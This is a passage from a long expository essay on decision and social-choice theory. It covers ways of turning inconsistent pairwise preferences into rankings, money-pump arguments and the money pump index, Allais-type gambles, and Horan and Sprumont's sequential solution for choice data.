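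- macrovertex autonomy, by which comparisons among the main courses don't affect the order of the soups.

Least squares satisfies both, as well as self-consistency. Autonomy holds because a change in the main courses' scores enters every soup's equation in the same way, so all the soups' scores move by the same amount. In the ring of four, options 1 and 2 don't form a macrovertex, since she has compared 4 with 1 but not 2, and 3 with 2 but not 1, so the weaker criteria allow their order to change. If she has compared every pair equally often, every group is a macrovertex, and each of the two criteria implies independence of irrelevant matches.

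Alternatively, one can weaken self-consistency. Under the weak version, an option with better results against equally strong rivals must still rank higher, but an option with the same results against stronger rivals need only rank at least as high. The row-sum method satisfies both this weak version and independence of irrelevant matches. In the ring of four, it ranks 1 and 2 equal, whichever of 3 and 4 she prefers.

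Csató also considers the generalised row-sum method, which adjusts each option's wins minus losses for the scores of its rivals. The scores x(i) solve

x(i) + ε Σ (x(i) − x(j)) = (1 + εmn) × (wins minus losses of i),

where the sum covers the comparisons of i with any j, n is the number of options, and m is the largest number of times the person has compared any one pair. The positive number ε sets the weight of the adjustment. As ε approaches zero the method approaches the row sum, and as ε grows its ranking approaches that of least squares.

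| Criterion | Row sum | Generalised row sum | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant matches | yes | no | no |
| Self-consistency | no | yes | yes |
| Macrovertex independence | yes | yes | yes |
| Macrovertex autonomy | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak self-consistency | yes | yes | yes |

A small adjustment doesn't reduce the conflict. In the ring with 4 preferred to 3, solving the equations gives option 1 ε/(1 + 3ε) times option 4's score, and option 2 the negative of option 1's score. However small ε is, option 1 ranks above option 2, and their order still flips when she reverses her preference between 3 and 4. If a tie counts as one comparison with a difference of zero, as in Csató's model, least squares gives options 4, 1, 2 and 3 the scores 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375.

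The row-sum method is unreliable when options face rivals of very different strength. Csató's example is a Swiss-system chess tournament, where each player meets only some of the others and those with weaker opponents collect points more easily. For a person's own preferences, the method makes the ranking depend too much on which pairs she happened to compare. An option she compared only with poor ones can rank above an option she compared only with good ones, even if none of her judgements supports that order.

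### Combining two sets of answers

A person might answer some questions one day and more the next. If each day's answers rank a above b, we would expect the combined answers to do so too. Order preservation requires this when every option has the same number of comparisons in each set of answers. In that case, it also requires the combined answers to rank a strictly above b if one set does so and the other ranks a at least level with b. Csató (2018), in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*, proves that this criterion also conflicts with self-consistency.

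On the first day, the person compares four options in the same ring as before and is indifferent every time. Under self-consistency, all four rank equal. On the second day, she compares 1 and 2 with each of 3 and 4. She prefers 3 to both 1 and 2, and finds 4 equal to both. Options 1 and 2 therefore tie, because they have the same results against the same options, and 3 ranks above 4 because its results are better.

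Order preservation requires the combined ranking to keep 1 and 2 level and put 3 above 4. But on the first day, 1 tied with 2 and 4, while 2 tied with 1 and 3. Since 3 ranks above 4 in the combined ranking, option 2 has the same results as option 1 against stronger rivals, so self-consistency puts 2 above 1. Least squares gives 1 a combined score of −0.21 and 2 a score of −0.13, although they tie on each day.

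Csató compares such failures to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in separate groups of data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Here the second day's answers change the meaning of the first day's, because a tie with 3 counts for more once she has shown that 3 is good. That seems a proper use of the new information and a reason to accept the loss of order preservation.

A stronger version of order preservation drops the condition about equal numbers of comparisons. Together with neutrality and the requirement that all options tie if every comparison is even, it implies independence of irrelevant matches. To see why, suppose that changing the comparison of k with l moves i from at least level with j to below j. Take four sets of answers:

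- the changed answers;
- the original answers with every result reversed;
- the original answers with i and j exchanged;
- the changed answers with every result reversed and i and j exchanged.

In each set, i ranks no higher than j, and in two of them it ranks strictly lower, so i must rank below j when we combine all four. But all the results cancel in the combination, so i and j must tie. (Reversing every result reverses the order of i and j because otherwise a set and its reversal would combine to something other than a tie.)

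The same paper shows that no procedure can satisfy self-consistency and treat all options and all days alike if it scores each day separately and then combines the scores. Suppose she prefers option 1 to option 4 on the first day, and on the second finds 1 equal to 2 and 3 equal to 4. Options 2 and 3 are interchangeable on each day, so they get equal scores. Over both days, however, 1 ranks above 4, so 2 should rank above 3 because it tied with the better option.

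### Resolving some options first

People rarely see all their options at once. If the diner meets a, c and d before b, she may resolve her preferences among those three first. Her preferences a→c→d→a form a cycle, for which the smallest-edit procedure returns three rankings. Suppose she adopts c, d, a, which replaces a→c with c→a. When she meets b, she adds her stated preferences a→b, b→c and b→d and applies the procedure again. The smallest edit now reverses a→b, which gives b, c, d, a. If she had resolved her preferences among all four meals at once, the result would have been a, b, c, d.

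The result depends on which of the three rankings she adopts:

| Ranking adopted for a, c, d | Result after adding b |
|---|---|
| a, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| c, d, a | b, c, d, a |
| d, a, c | a, b, d, c; b, d, a, c; or d, a, b, c |

The ranking b, c, d, a reverses two of her original preferences, a→b and a→c, when reversing one would have been enough. The ranking a, b, d, c is worse, because reversing c→d is unnecessary once d→a is reversed. Each step makes the smallest change to her preferences at that point. But after the first step, those preferences include c→a or d→c, which she adopted only to break a tie between rankings and which now count as much as her original ones. She can avoid this by keeping a record of her original preferences and starting again from them whenever a new option is added.

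Least squares can also give a different result when applied in stages. It first ranks a, c and d equal. If she records each of these indifferences as two opposite arrows and then adds b, the scores are 0.25 for b, 0.11 for a, and −0.18 for c and d. This puts b alone in first place, whereas resolving all four at once leaves a and b tied. The results differ because each indifference counts as two comparisons. If it counts as one, they agree.

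Splitting the work does no harm if the groups are levels created by complete domination, since the smallest-edit procedure resolves each level separately anyway.

niplav proves a related result about ontological crises, in which a new picture of the world forces an agent to carry its preferences over to new options. Each old option may turn out to be several new ones to different degrees, and the strength of a preference between two new options is the strength of the old preference multiplied by both degrees. Ideally, it shouldn't matter whether the agent resolves its preferences after every change or only at the end. Least squares fails this test.

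In niplav's example, the agent prefers a to b with strength 1. It then learns that a is d to degree 0.28, and that b is c to degree 0.57 and e to degree 0.43. It now prefers d to c with strength 0.16 and d to e with strength 0.12, and has no preference between c and e. A second change removes d, turns c into f to degree 0.014, and turns e into f to degree 0.34 and g to degree 0.66.

If the agent waits until the end, both its preferences have disappeared along with d, and least squares ranks f and g equal. If it resolves after the first change, e scores 0.04 higher than c. Part of this preference remains after the second change, and g ends up about 0.0004 above f.

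In this case, resolving early preserves little information that the agent would otherwise lose, because c and e are both parts of b, and the agent had only one attitude towards b. It prefers d to c more strongly than it prefers d to e only because more of b turned out to be c. The preference for e over c therefore comes from how niplav's method carries strengths over to the new options, and waiting until the end gives the more sensible answer.

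niplav conjectures that some procedure gives the same result either way. As stated, this is easy to satisfy, since a procedure that ranks all options equal does so. If the procedure must also satisfy identity, the condition brings back part of pairwise independence. Suppose the second change removes d and leaves c and e as they are. An agent that waits then has no information about c and e, whatever it thought of them in relation to d. An agent that resolves after the first change already has an order for c and e, which identity preserves. The two can agree in every such case only if the order of c and e never depends on how they compare with d.

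## How much consistency does protection from exploitation require?

A diner who prefers meal d to meal a, c to d, and a to c can lose money by acting on her preferences. Suppose she starts with a. She pays a dollar to swap it for d, a second to swap d for c, and a third to swap c for a. She now has her first meal back and three dollars less, and her preferences give her no reason to stop. This cycle of trades is called a money pump, and the threat of such losses is a common argument for making preferences consistent.

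A full ranking would protect her. But a procedure that produces one may have to reverse some of her preferences and invent others to fill gaps, so it matters whether less consistency would protect her equally well.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to defend the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms one at a time. Preferences fail his test if they lead someone to pay for a thing she could have kept for free, even though she knew from the start which offers were coming. One payment is enough, so the first two swaps can be free. The test includes advance knowledge because someone can lose to a better-informed trader even if nothing is wrong with her preferences.

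The argument also assumes that the diner will pay at least a little for a meal she strictly prefers, and that her preferences stay the same throughout the trading. Finally, it assumes that at each offer she considers only the options still open to her, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Much of the dispute over money pumps is about this last assumption, and the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that it is unrealistic.

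Foresight stops the simple pump. Suppose the first two swaps are free and only the last costs a dollar. The diner can reason backwards from the last offer. If she accepted c at the second offer, she would then pay the dollar to swap it for a. She prefers d to having a and a dollar less, so she would keep d. She can therefore safely accept the first swap, and she ends up with d without paying anything.

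Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, presented a pump that works even on people who reason this way, provided the exploiter is persistent. Reasoning backwards has a weakness of its own, however. It usually assumes that the agent would still choose rationally, and expect to do so, after she had already made an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find that implausible. The pump that Gustafsson uses in his book avoids the assumption. Applied to the meals, it consists of up to three offers to a diner who holds a:

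1. she can pay a dollar to keep a and end the bargaining;
2. if she refuses, she can swap a for c at no charge;
3. if she refuses again, she can swap a for d at no charge.

At the third offer she would take d, so refusing the second offer leads to d. She prefers c to d, so she would accept c at the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to c, and she prefers a to c even if a costs her a dollar. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept a for free by refusing all three offers.

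This reasoning doesn't rely on what she would do after a mistake. If she could reach the third offer without making a mistake, she would take d there, so refusing c at the second offer would have been a mistake. If she could reach the second offer without making a mistake, she would accept c there, so refusing the first offer would have been a mistake. By adding more such offers, a trader could extract over a million dollars from her, as long as small payments don't affect her preferences among the meals.

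### Which repairs stop the pump

Bossert and Suzumura hold that Suzumura consistency is exactly what a person needs to avoid a money pump. In their account, she accepts a swap if she finds the new option at least as good as the old one, and she pays only for a strict improvement. A money pump therefore requires a cycle with a strict preference in it, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles.

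On this account, the diner only has to delete d→a to protect herself from exploitation. That leaves a and d uncompared, so she refuses to swap one for the other. The ranking a, b, c, d also adds a→d, which she doesn't need for protection.

Her safety depends on refusing swaps between uncompared options. Suppose she instead accepts any swap unless she prefers what she already has. She gives up a for d at no charge, pays to swap d for c, and pays again to swap c for a. Deleting d→a makes the first trade free, but the money pump still works. She can stop it by adding a→d, which follows by transitivity from a→c and c→d.

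Cycles that include indifference are dangerous too. Take the coffee drinker who finds a as good as b and b as good as c, but prefers a to c. Write a⁻ for cup a with a small charge, and b⁻ for cup b with a small charge. Gustafsson's method turns her preferences into a strict cycle:

1. She prefers a to c by some margin, so if the charge is small enough she also prefers a⁻ to c.
2. She finds b as good as a, so she prefers b to a⁻. If the charge on b is small enough, she also prefers b⁻ to a⁻.
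3. She finds c as good as b, so she prefers c to b⁻.

So she prefers a⁻ to c, c to b⁻ and b⁻ to a⁻, and a trader can exploit that cycle like any other. The argument assumes that even a small charge turns indifference into a preference, but it doesn't assume she can compare every pair of options.

Even a full ranking doesn't protect someone who considers each offer separately. She might face an endless series of offers, each giving her more money than the last, on the condition that if she accepts them all she must return everything and pay a fee. Each acceptance looks like an improvement, so she accepts them all and ends up paying the fee. Gustafsson replies that rational foresight can't require her to accept them all. If she expected to accept every later offer, accepting the first would lead to the fee, so she should refuse it.

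### Options that nobody can compare

Gustafsson does not accept that Suzumura consistency is enough, because he thinks people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited too. In his sense, someone has a gap between two options only if she would rank neither at least as high as the other even after comparing them, so merely not having compared them yet is not enough.

Suppose someone can't compare an apple, x, with an orange, y. Let x⁻ be the apple with a ten-cent charge. She prefers x to x⁻ but can't compare either with y. As with the panda and the pyramids, a small change to one option needn't make the two comparable.

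She can now swap x for y and then y for x⁻. Neither swap goes against any of her preferences, yet she ends up with the same apple and ten cents less. Her only strict preference is for x over x⁻, so her preferences are transitive and contain no cycle.

This pump is unreliable for the trader, because she may stop at y. With foresight she can also avoid it. Giving up x might leave her with x⁻ and can't lead to anything she prefers to x, so Gustafsson argues that she should keep x. But the same caution costs her money in a longer series of choices. Let x⁻⁻ be the apple with twice the charge, and y⁻ the orange with a charge. She starts with x and faces up to four choices:

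1. take x⁻ or go on;
2. take x⁻⁻ or go on;
3. take y or go on;
4. take x or y⁻.

At the fourth choice she might take either y⁻ or x. So at the third, going on could leave her with y⁻, which is worse than y, or with x, which she doesn't prefer to y. Being cautious, she takes y. At the second choice she therefore faces x⁻⁻ or y, and might take either. At the first, going on could leave her with x⁻⁻, which is worse than x⁻, and offers nothing she prefers to x⁻. So she takes x⁻ and pays for an apple she could have kept for free.

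A person who remembers her earlier choices can protect herself from exploitation by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed this rule in a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, and Sami Petersen has since given a formal account of how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses.

The rule protects her in the series of four choices. By the fourth choice she has turned down y, so she can't take y⁻ and takes x instead. At the second choice she has already turned down x⁻, so she can't take x⁻⁻. If she goes on at the first choice, she therefore ends up with x or y. Neither is worse than x⁻, and x is better, so she has no reason to pay.

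Planning ahead protects an agent from exploitation in any finite series of offers that doesn't involve chance, as long as her strict preferences contain no cycle. Before the first offer, she lists every outcome she could end up with, counting the same object at different prices as different outcomes. She then picks an outcome such that she prefers none of the others to it. Such an outcome must exist, because if every outcome on a finite list had another that she preferred to it, her preferences would contain a cycle. She then makes the choices that lead to it. Each choice can only remove outcomes from the list, so she never prefers an outcome that is still available to the one she picked, and she can follow the plan without acting against a preference.

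Gustafsson doubts that rationality can require a policy like this, which he traces to an earlier paper by Rabinowicz. The person rejected plans that ended in y⁻ because y was better, but y is no longer available by the fourth choice, so it's hard to see why taking y⁻ would then be irrational.

This may be a good reply if the question is whether rationality permits gaps. But someone who only wants protection can adopt the policy whether or not rationality requires it, and she loses nothing by her own standards. When chance plays no part, she can keep her gaps if she removes the cycles and sticks to a plan. Someone who can't rely on herself to stick to a plan has a reason to fill the gaps as well. Tossing a coin whenever two options are incomparable won't protect her, because, as niplav notes following Gustafsson, a trader can then profit from her on average.

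### What breaking the cycles costs

To be safe from exploitation, someone with cyclic preferences has to drop at least one strict preference in every cycle or turn it into indifference. For the diner, dropping d→a is enough. The person with ten separate cycles among her 30 restaurants must give up at least ten preferences.

Protection from exploitation also conflicts with pairwise independence, because pairwise independence and identity together leave every cycle in place. The proof doesn't require the resulting preferences to be complete, so the conflict applies even to a procedure meant only to remove cycles, not to fill gaps.

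Some protection takes little computation. Each strict preference agrees either with a given order of the options or with its reverse, so one of the two keeps at least half of the strict preferences. Counting the preferences that agree with the order shows which one does. For the diner, the order b, d, c, a keeps three of the six preferences, and so does its reverse.

No method of turning pairwise preferences into an order can guarantee to keep noticeably more than half of them. If coin tosses decide which option a person prefers in each pair of n options, the chance that a given order agrees with at least 51 per cent of the preferences shrinks exponentially with n². The number of possible orders grows more slowly, at about the rate of e^(n log n). So when n is large enough, the chance that any order keeps 51 per cent is less than one, which means that for some sets of preferences no order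 does.

This method can change preferences that need no repair if it is applied to all the options at once. It's better to find the groups of options that cycles connect, keep every preference between options in different groups, and use the method only inside each group. This still takes polynomial time and keeps at least half of the strict preferences. If the person's preferences already form a ranking, it changes nothing. For the diner, it may still reverse three preferences when reversing one would be enough, and finding the smallest set of reversals is NP-hard in general.

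Resistance to exploitation can't be the only criterion, because it depends only on the final preferences. A procedure could ignore the diner's stated preferences and make her indifferent between all four meals. This would protect her completely, since she would never pay for a swap, but she also couldn't object if someone always gave her d.

### Acting on several answers

A procedure may return several rankings, for instance because it has to keep every consistent part. Each ranking protects a person who always follows it, but switching between them can expose her to the pump again. For example, the three nearest rankings for the cycle a→c→d→a are a, c, d; c, d, a; and d, a, c. If the diner holds a and uses d, a, c on Monday, she pays to swap a for d. On Tuesday she uses c, d, a and pays to swap d for c. On Wednesday she uses a, c, d and pays to swap c for a, which she held at the start.

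An agent who is undecided between two rankings can lose money in this way even when both rankings agree that she ends up worse off. Gustafsson discusses an example by Rabinowicz in which one ranking puts y first, then x, then x⁻, and the other puts x first, then x⁻, then y. The agent swaps x for y following the first ranking, then y for x⁻ following the second. She ends up with x⁻ instead of x, although both rankings put x above x⁻.

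The diner could instead trade only when all her rankings agree. Her working preferences would then contain no cycle, but they would usually have gaps. For the cycle of three, every pair would be a gap, since the three rankings don't agree about any pair. If she holds d, she won't swap it for c, although she stated that she prefers c. If she needs preferences without gaps, she can pick one ranking at random, write it down and use it from then on. The trader then can't exploit her, but chance determines which of her stated preferences she gives up.

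### How much money is at stake

A money pump shows that a loss is possible, but not how large it would be. In 2011, Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed measuring the size of the loss with the money pump index, which they calculate from records of what people bought and at what prices.

Suppose a household spends $5 on food each week. In the first week bread costs $2 and rice $1, and the household buys two loaves and one bag of rice. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys one loaf and two bags. These purchases are inconsistent because each week the household could have bought the other week's basket for $4 and kept a dollar. A trader who bought each basket in the week when it was cheap would pay $8 for the food that cost the household $10. The index is this difference as a share of the household's spending, here 20 per cent.

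In general, let pᵢ be the prices in period i and xᵢ the basket bought then, and suppose that in each period of a cycle the household could have afforded the next period's basket. The index is

Σ pᵢ·(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) ÷ Σ pᵢ·xᵢ,

where the basket after the last one is the first. Echenique, Lee and Shum applied it to households' food purchases. They found many inconsistencies, but the sums a trader could have extracted were on average small compared with what the households spent.

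A person with a low index has less reason to give up preferences for protection. The index also reflects how much a person could lose, which a count of arrows leaves out. Two diners can state the same six preferences, and so have the same graph, although one would pay ten dollars to get d instead of a and the other only a cent. The first diner has far more to lose.

### Preferences over gambles

Breaking cycles isn't enough to protect someone from exploitation when the options involve chance. In the Allais choices, a person prefers $1 million for sure to a gamble that offers a chance of $5 million and a small risk of nothing, but she prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. These preferences contain no cycle, because she could rank all four options without giving up either preference.

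Gustafsson shows that a trader can exploit her all the same. Suppose she holds a ticket, and a coin toss will decide which gamble it gives her. On heads she gets the 11 per cent chance of $1 million. On tails she gets the gamble from the first choice. After the toss, the trader will offer to improve her position for a fee of two dollars. On heads she can have the 10 per cent chance of $5 million instead, and on tails the certain million. If two dollars is little enough to her, she will accept in either case. Yet before the toss, the two swaps together make no difference to her chances:

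| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no swap | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Tails, no swap | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| **Overall, no swaps** | **5%** | **50%** | **45%** |
| Heads, after swap | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Tails, after swap | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Overall, after swaps** | **5%** | **50%** | **45%** |

If she foresees that she will pay two dollars for nothing, she will pay the trader one dollar before the toss to stay away. She could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer. The argument assumes only that she dislikes having the same chances of the same prizes with less money, not that she is neutral about risk. Gustafsson points out that Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts a stronger principle.

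A procedure that works on a graph of prizes can't detect the inconsistency in the Allais choices. In the graphs that niplav considers for gambles, each arrow has a weight that measures how strongly the person prefers one prize to another. The preferences are consistent if the weight from a to c always equals the weight from a to b plus the weight from b to c, which is equivalent to giving each prize a utility. The first Allais choice implies that the step from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times the step from $1 million to $5 million, and the second implies that it is worth less than ten times as much. The graph can't represent both choices because it has only one weight for each step.

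niplav gives a simpler case with two prizes, α and β. An agent prefers a 75 per cent chance of α, with β otherwise, to a 25 per cent chance. But it prefers a 30 per cent chance of α to a 70 per cent chance. The first preference requires an arrow from α to β and the second an arrow from β to α. Drawing both arrows records that there is a conflict, but the graph no longer shows which gambles the agent prefers. The alternative is to record a preference for every pair of gambles, but even two prizes allow infinitely many gambles, and niplav found no method for repairing such preferences in general.

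The task is manageable if the person compares only a finite list of gambles. Each comparison then becomes an inequality between expected utilities. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1 and $1 million a utility of v, the first Allais choice requires v > 0.89v + 0.10, or v > 10/11. The second requires 0.10 > 0.11v, or v < 10/11.

We can measure the distance to expected utility by the number of comparisons we must drop. The Allais choices are one comparison away, but the count doesn't determine which of the two to drop. Setting v above 10/11 keeps the preference for the certain million, and setting it below keeps the preference for the 10 per cent chance of $5 million. If we instead choose the utilities that minimise the total squared shortfall from a margin that is the same for both choices, v is exactly 10/11 and the person is indifferent in both.

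A computer can quickly check whether any utilities satisfy a finite list of such inequalities. Finding the fewest comparisons to drop so that some utilities satisfy the rest is NP-hard, because when every outcome is certain, the problem is the same as finding a minimum feedback arc set.

Protection from a sure loss doesn't require all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose someone prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Her preferences violate continuity. Gustafsson concedes that his argument for this axiom is almost, but not quite, a money pump, because she would pay a fixed sum to avoid an arbitrarily small risk and so would get something for her money. He also cites a rule that satisfies the other three axioms, violates continuity and never leads to a sure loss. The rule compares gambles by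 their chances of the worst outcome, then, if those are equal, by their chances of the next worst, and so on.

### Keeping the preferences and holding to a plan

A person might keep her Allais preferences and protect herself by committing to a plan. Before the coin toss, she decides to refuse both swaps, and she then refuses whichever one the trader offers. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute chooser is safe from exploitation, but he argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because the requirements of rationality apply to each action separately and not to a series of actions.

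Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice. In the most direct one, the person acts against her preference when the time comes. After heads she prefers the swap, even with the fee, but refuses because of her plan. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since her preferences are supposed to include everything she cares about. Here resoluteness demands more than it did of the person with the apple and the orange, who could always choose a plan she would never prefer to abandon. The diner with the cycle has no such plan. If she plans to refuse all three of the trader's offers and keep a, for example, she will prefer to take d at the last one.

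Other versions are meant to remove the temptation. Mark Machina argued that the outcomes a person might have had can rationally affect what she prefers now. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Once one child, Abigail, has won the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The mother's preferences can then be explained without appealing to what might have happened.

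The Allais chooser could say something similar. Getting nothing after passing up a guaranteed million may feel worse than getting nothing when she was likely to get nothing anyway. If we treat these as different outcomes, her choices no longer conflict. Gustafsson limits such redescriptions to differences that a person can rationally care about, because without a limit any series of choices would count as consistent. He thinks it isn't rational to care, for its own sake, about having followed a plan or avoided a money pump. Critics can fairly reply that this is a judgement about what people should value, which can't be derived from the structure of their preferences.

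A person could also bind herself so that she can't accept the later offers, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast. Gustafsson answers that this adds an option to the original choice, and she won't take that option if it costs enough. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, notes the more general objection that people may be able to avoid the threat of exploitation while remaining irrational, and argues that a newer, synchronic version of the pump is open to parallel objections.

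In the remaining version, the person changes her preferences when she adopts the plan, so she no longer wants to depart from it. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, because the person avoids the pump by giving up the preferences that made it possible. The diner would be carrying out a resolution procedure as she adopts her plan. If she resolves to keep a and comes to prefer it to d, she has reversed d→a, as the smallest edit would. But if she planned to end up with d, she would change different preferences, so deciding to be resolute doesn't determine which ones she should give up.

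## Which criteria pick out one ranking from a record of choices?

If someone states only the cycle a→b→c→a, their preferences give no reason to put any of the three options first, and no neutral procedure can return a single strict ranking. A procedure is neutral if renaming the options only renames them in its answer. Suppose we rename a as b, b as c and c as a. The stated preferences become b→c, c→a and a→b, the same three as before, so a neutral procedure's answer must also stay the same. But the renaming turns the ranking a, b, c into b, c, a, and it changes every other strict ranking too, so none of them can be the answer.

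The conflict arises exactly when some renaming of the options leaves the stated preferences unchanged. If no renaming does, the procedure can pick any ranking for the graph and apply any renaming of the options to that ranking too. This works for the diner's four meals because each has a unique place in the graph. Only a and b win two comparisons each, a beats b, and c beats d. Among graphs with a strict preference on every pair of four options, a renaming can leave the preferences unchanged only if three options form a cycle and the fourth beats all of them or loses to all of them. Missing preferences can also create this symmetry. If the diner had stated only a→b, exchanging c and d would change nothing.

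A neutral procedure can return a three-way tie for the cycle, as least squares does, or several rankings, as the smallest-edit procedure does. The smallest-edit procedure returns three rankings, which the renaming turns into one another. A procedure that isn't neutral can pick one ranking, for example by settling such cases alphabetically. The remaining option is to collect more data.

### Choices from every menu

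Suppose the person chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, and then chooses a when all three are available. The last choice breaks the symmetry among the three options, because a is the only one she chose from the full set.

When the record contains one choice from every menu (every set of two or more options), neutrality never rules out a single strict ranking. A renaming that leaves such a record unchanged must keep the option chosen from the full menu in place. It must then also keep in place the option chosen from the menu of those that remain, and so on down to the last option, so the only such renaming is the one that changes nothing.

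Such a record takes many choices. Three options form four menus, four options form 11 and ten options form 1,013.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel read the record cautiously, counting x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the record covers every menu, this relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose 1 were better than 2, 2 better than 3 and 3 better than 1. Then whatever the person chose from {1, 2, 3}, a better option was available, which the definition rules out. The same argument works for longer cycles.

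The person with the cycle never chooses b when a is available, and never chooses c when b is available. The relation doesn't compare a with c, since she has chosen each when the other was available. But only the ranking a, b, c puts a above b and b above c, so the extra choice determines the whole ranking.

Often the relation leaves more open. Take someone who makes these four choices:

- 3 from {1, 2, 3};
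- 1 from {1, 2};
- 1 from {1, 3};
- 2 from {2, 3}.

Her choices between pairs all fit the ranking 1, 2, 3, but she chooses 3 when all the options are available. The relation places 1 above 2 but doesn't rank 3 against either, so three rankings are consistent with it: 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; and 3, 1, 2.

Bernheim and Rangel describe their relation as the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. Any procedure that ranks a pair their relation leaves unranked has to overrule one of the person's choices. Ranking 1 above 3 overrules her choice from the full menu, and ranking 3 above 1 overrules her choice from {1, 3}.

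### The sequential solution

In *Welfare criteria from choice*, Horan and Sprumont (2015) look for procedures that return one strict ranking of all the options for each record. They arrive at the sequential solution, which ranks first the option the person chooses from the full menu, second the option she chooses once that one is removed, and so on. For the record above, 3 comes first, then 1 because she chooses it from {1, 2}, and 2 comes last. Horan and Sprumont call this a "folk" procedure, and it had already appeared in earlier books on individual and group choice.

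The sequential solution always respects Bernheim and Rangel's relation. If it ranks y above x, the person chose y from a menu that still contained x, so x can't be better than y under that relation.

Horan and Sprumont prove that the sequential solution is the only procedure that meets three criteria:

- admissibility, which is identity for choice data: if all the choices follow one ranking, the procedure returns that ranking;
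- neutrality;
- persistence: if two records receive the same ranking, so does every record between them.

A record lies between two others if, for every menu, its choice agrees with at least one of theirs.

With three options, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible records and six rankings. A procedure assigns a ranking to each record, so there are 6²⁴ procedures, or about 4.7 quintillion. The records fall into four groups of six, and those within a group differ only in how the options are named. Once a neutral procedure assigns a ranking to one record in a group, its rankings for the other five are determined. Admissibility determines the rankings for one of the groups, which leaves 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 procedures. Only one of these satisfies persistence.

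The proof for three options looks at the records to which the procedure assigns the ranking 1, 2, 3.

1. By persistence, any menu-by-menu mixture of these records also gets the ranking 1, 2, 3. So each menu has a list of permitted choices, and the records are exactly the combinations of permitted choices.
2. By admissibility, the record that follows 1, 2, 3 is among them, and the record that follows 1, 3, 2 is not. These two records differ only in the choice from {2, 3}, so the only permitted choice from that menu is 2.
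3. By neutrality, each of the six rankings gets the same number of records, 24/6 = 4. The numbers of permitted choices from {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 3} must therefore multiply to 4, which means that the full menu has either one permitted choice or two.
4. In 18 of the 24 records, the choices between pairs contain no cycle. By neutrality, each ranking gets three of these. Whether the pairs contain a cycle doesn't depend on the choice from the full menu, so with two permitted choices there the number would be even. The full menu therefore has one permitted choice, which by admissibility is 1.
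5. Both choices from {1, 2} and both from {1, 3} must then be permitted, to make four records.

Like the sequential solution, the procedure therefore returns the ranking 1, 2, 3 exactly when the person chooses 1 from the full menu and 2 from {2, 3}. By neutrality, the corresponding rule holds for the other rankings. For more than three options, Horan and Sprumont use induction and longer counting arguments of the same kind.

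None of the three criteria is redundant, because dropping any one of them lets in another procedure:

- Without admissibility, a procedure can return the sequential solution upside down.
- Without neutrality, it can follow the choices between pairs when they form a ranking. When they form a cycle, it puts option 1 first and keeps the person's choice between the other two.
- Without persistence, it can rank three options by how often the person chose them and settle ties by her choice between the tied options.

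### What persistence costs

The sequential solution returns 3, 1, 2 for the record above, which contradicts her choices from {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The ranking 1, 2, 3 contradicts only her choice from the full menu. So a procedure that meets all three criteria can't always return the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. With three options, this conflict occurs in six of the 24 possible records, those in which the person picks an option from the full menu but rejects it in both pairs that contain it.

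The number of choices that the sequential solution needlessly contradicts can grow quickly with the number of options. Suppose someone's choices from ten options all follow the ranking 1, 2, …, 10, except that she picks 10 from the full menu. The sequential solution uses only nine of her 1,013 choices and puts 10 first. It therefore contradicts 510 of them, whereas the ranking 1, 2, …, 10 contradicts only one.

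Persistence is the source of the conflict, as three records show:

| Menu | First record | Second record | A record between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Ranking that contradicts the fewest choices** | **1, 2, 3** | **1, 2, 3** | **3, 1, 2** |

The first two records each depart from the ranking 1, 2, 3 in a single choice, and both departures favour 3 over 1. The last record contains both departures. One such choice looks like a slip, but two together look like a preference for 3. Persistence rules out this seemingly reasonable inference because it requires the ranking 1, 2, 3 for all three records.

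Horan and Sprumont call persistence natural, but don't claim that it is morally compelling. They argue that with so many possible procedures, some condition of this kind is unavoidable. They also think of the records as belonging to different people. A government that adds up welfare across a population should judge similar people coherently, and persistence is one account of coherence. This gives persistence some force in public policy, but less for a person who only wants to put her own choices in order.

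Weak persistence is a less demanding criterion. If a procedure assigns a ranking to a record, and we replace some of the choices that contradict the ranking with ones that follow it, the procedure should still assign that ranking. Choosing a ranking that contradicts the fewest choices fits well with this criterion. Each replacement removes one contradiction from the assigned ranking and at most one from any other, so the assigned ranking remains among those with the fewest contradictions.

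Ranking three options by how often the person chose them satisfies admissibility, neutrality and weak persistence, and it respects Bernheim and Rangel's relation. The resulting ranking contradicts as few choices as possible in all 24 records. So for three options, persistence is the only one of these criteria one has to give up. Horan and Sprumont leave open the general question of which procedures satisfy neutrality and weak persistence and also respect the relation.

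### Counting swaps

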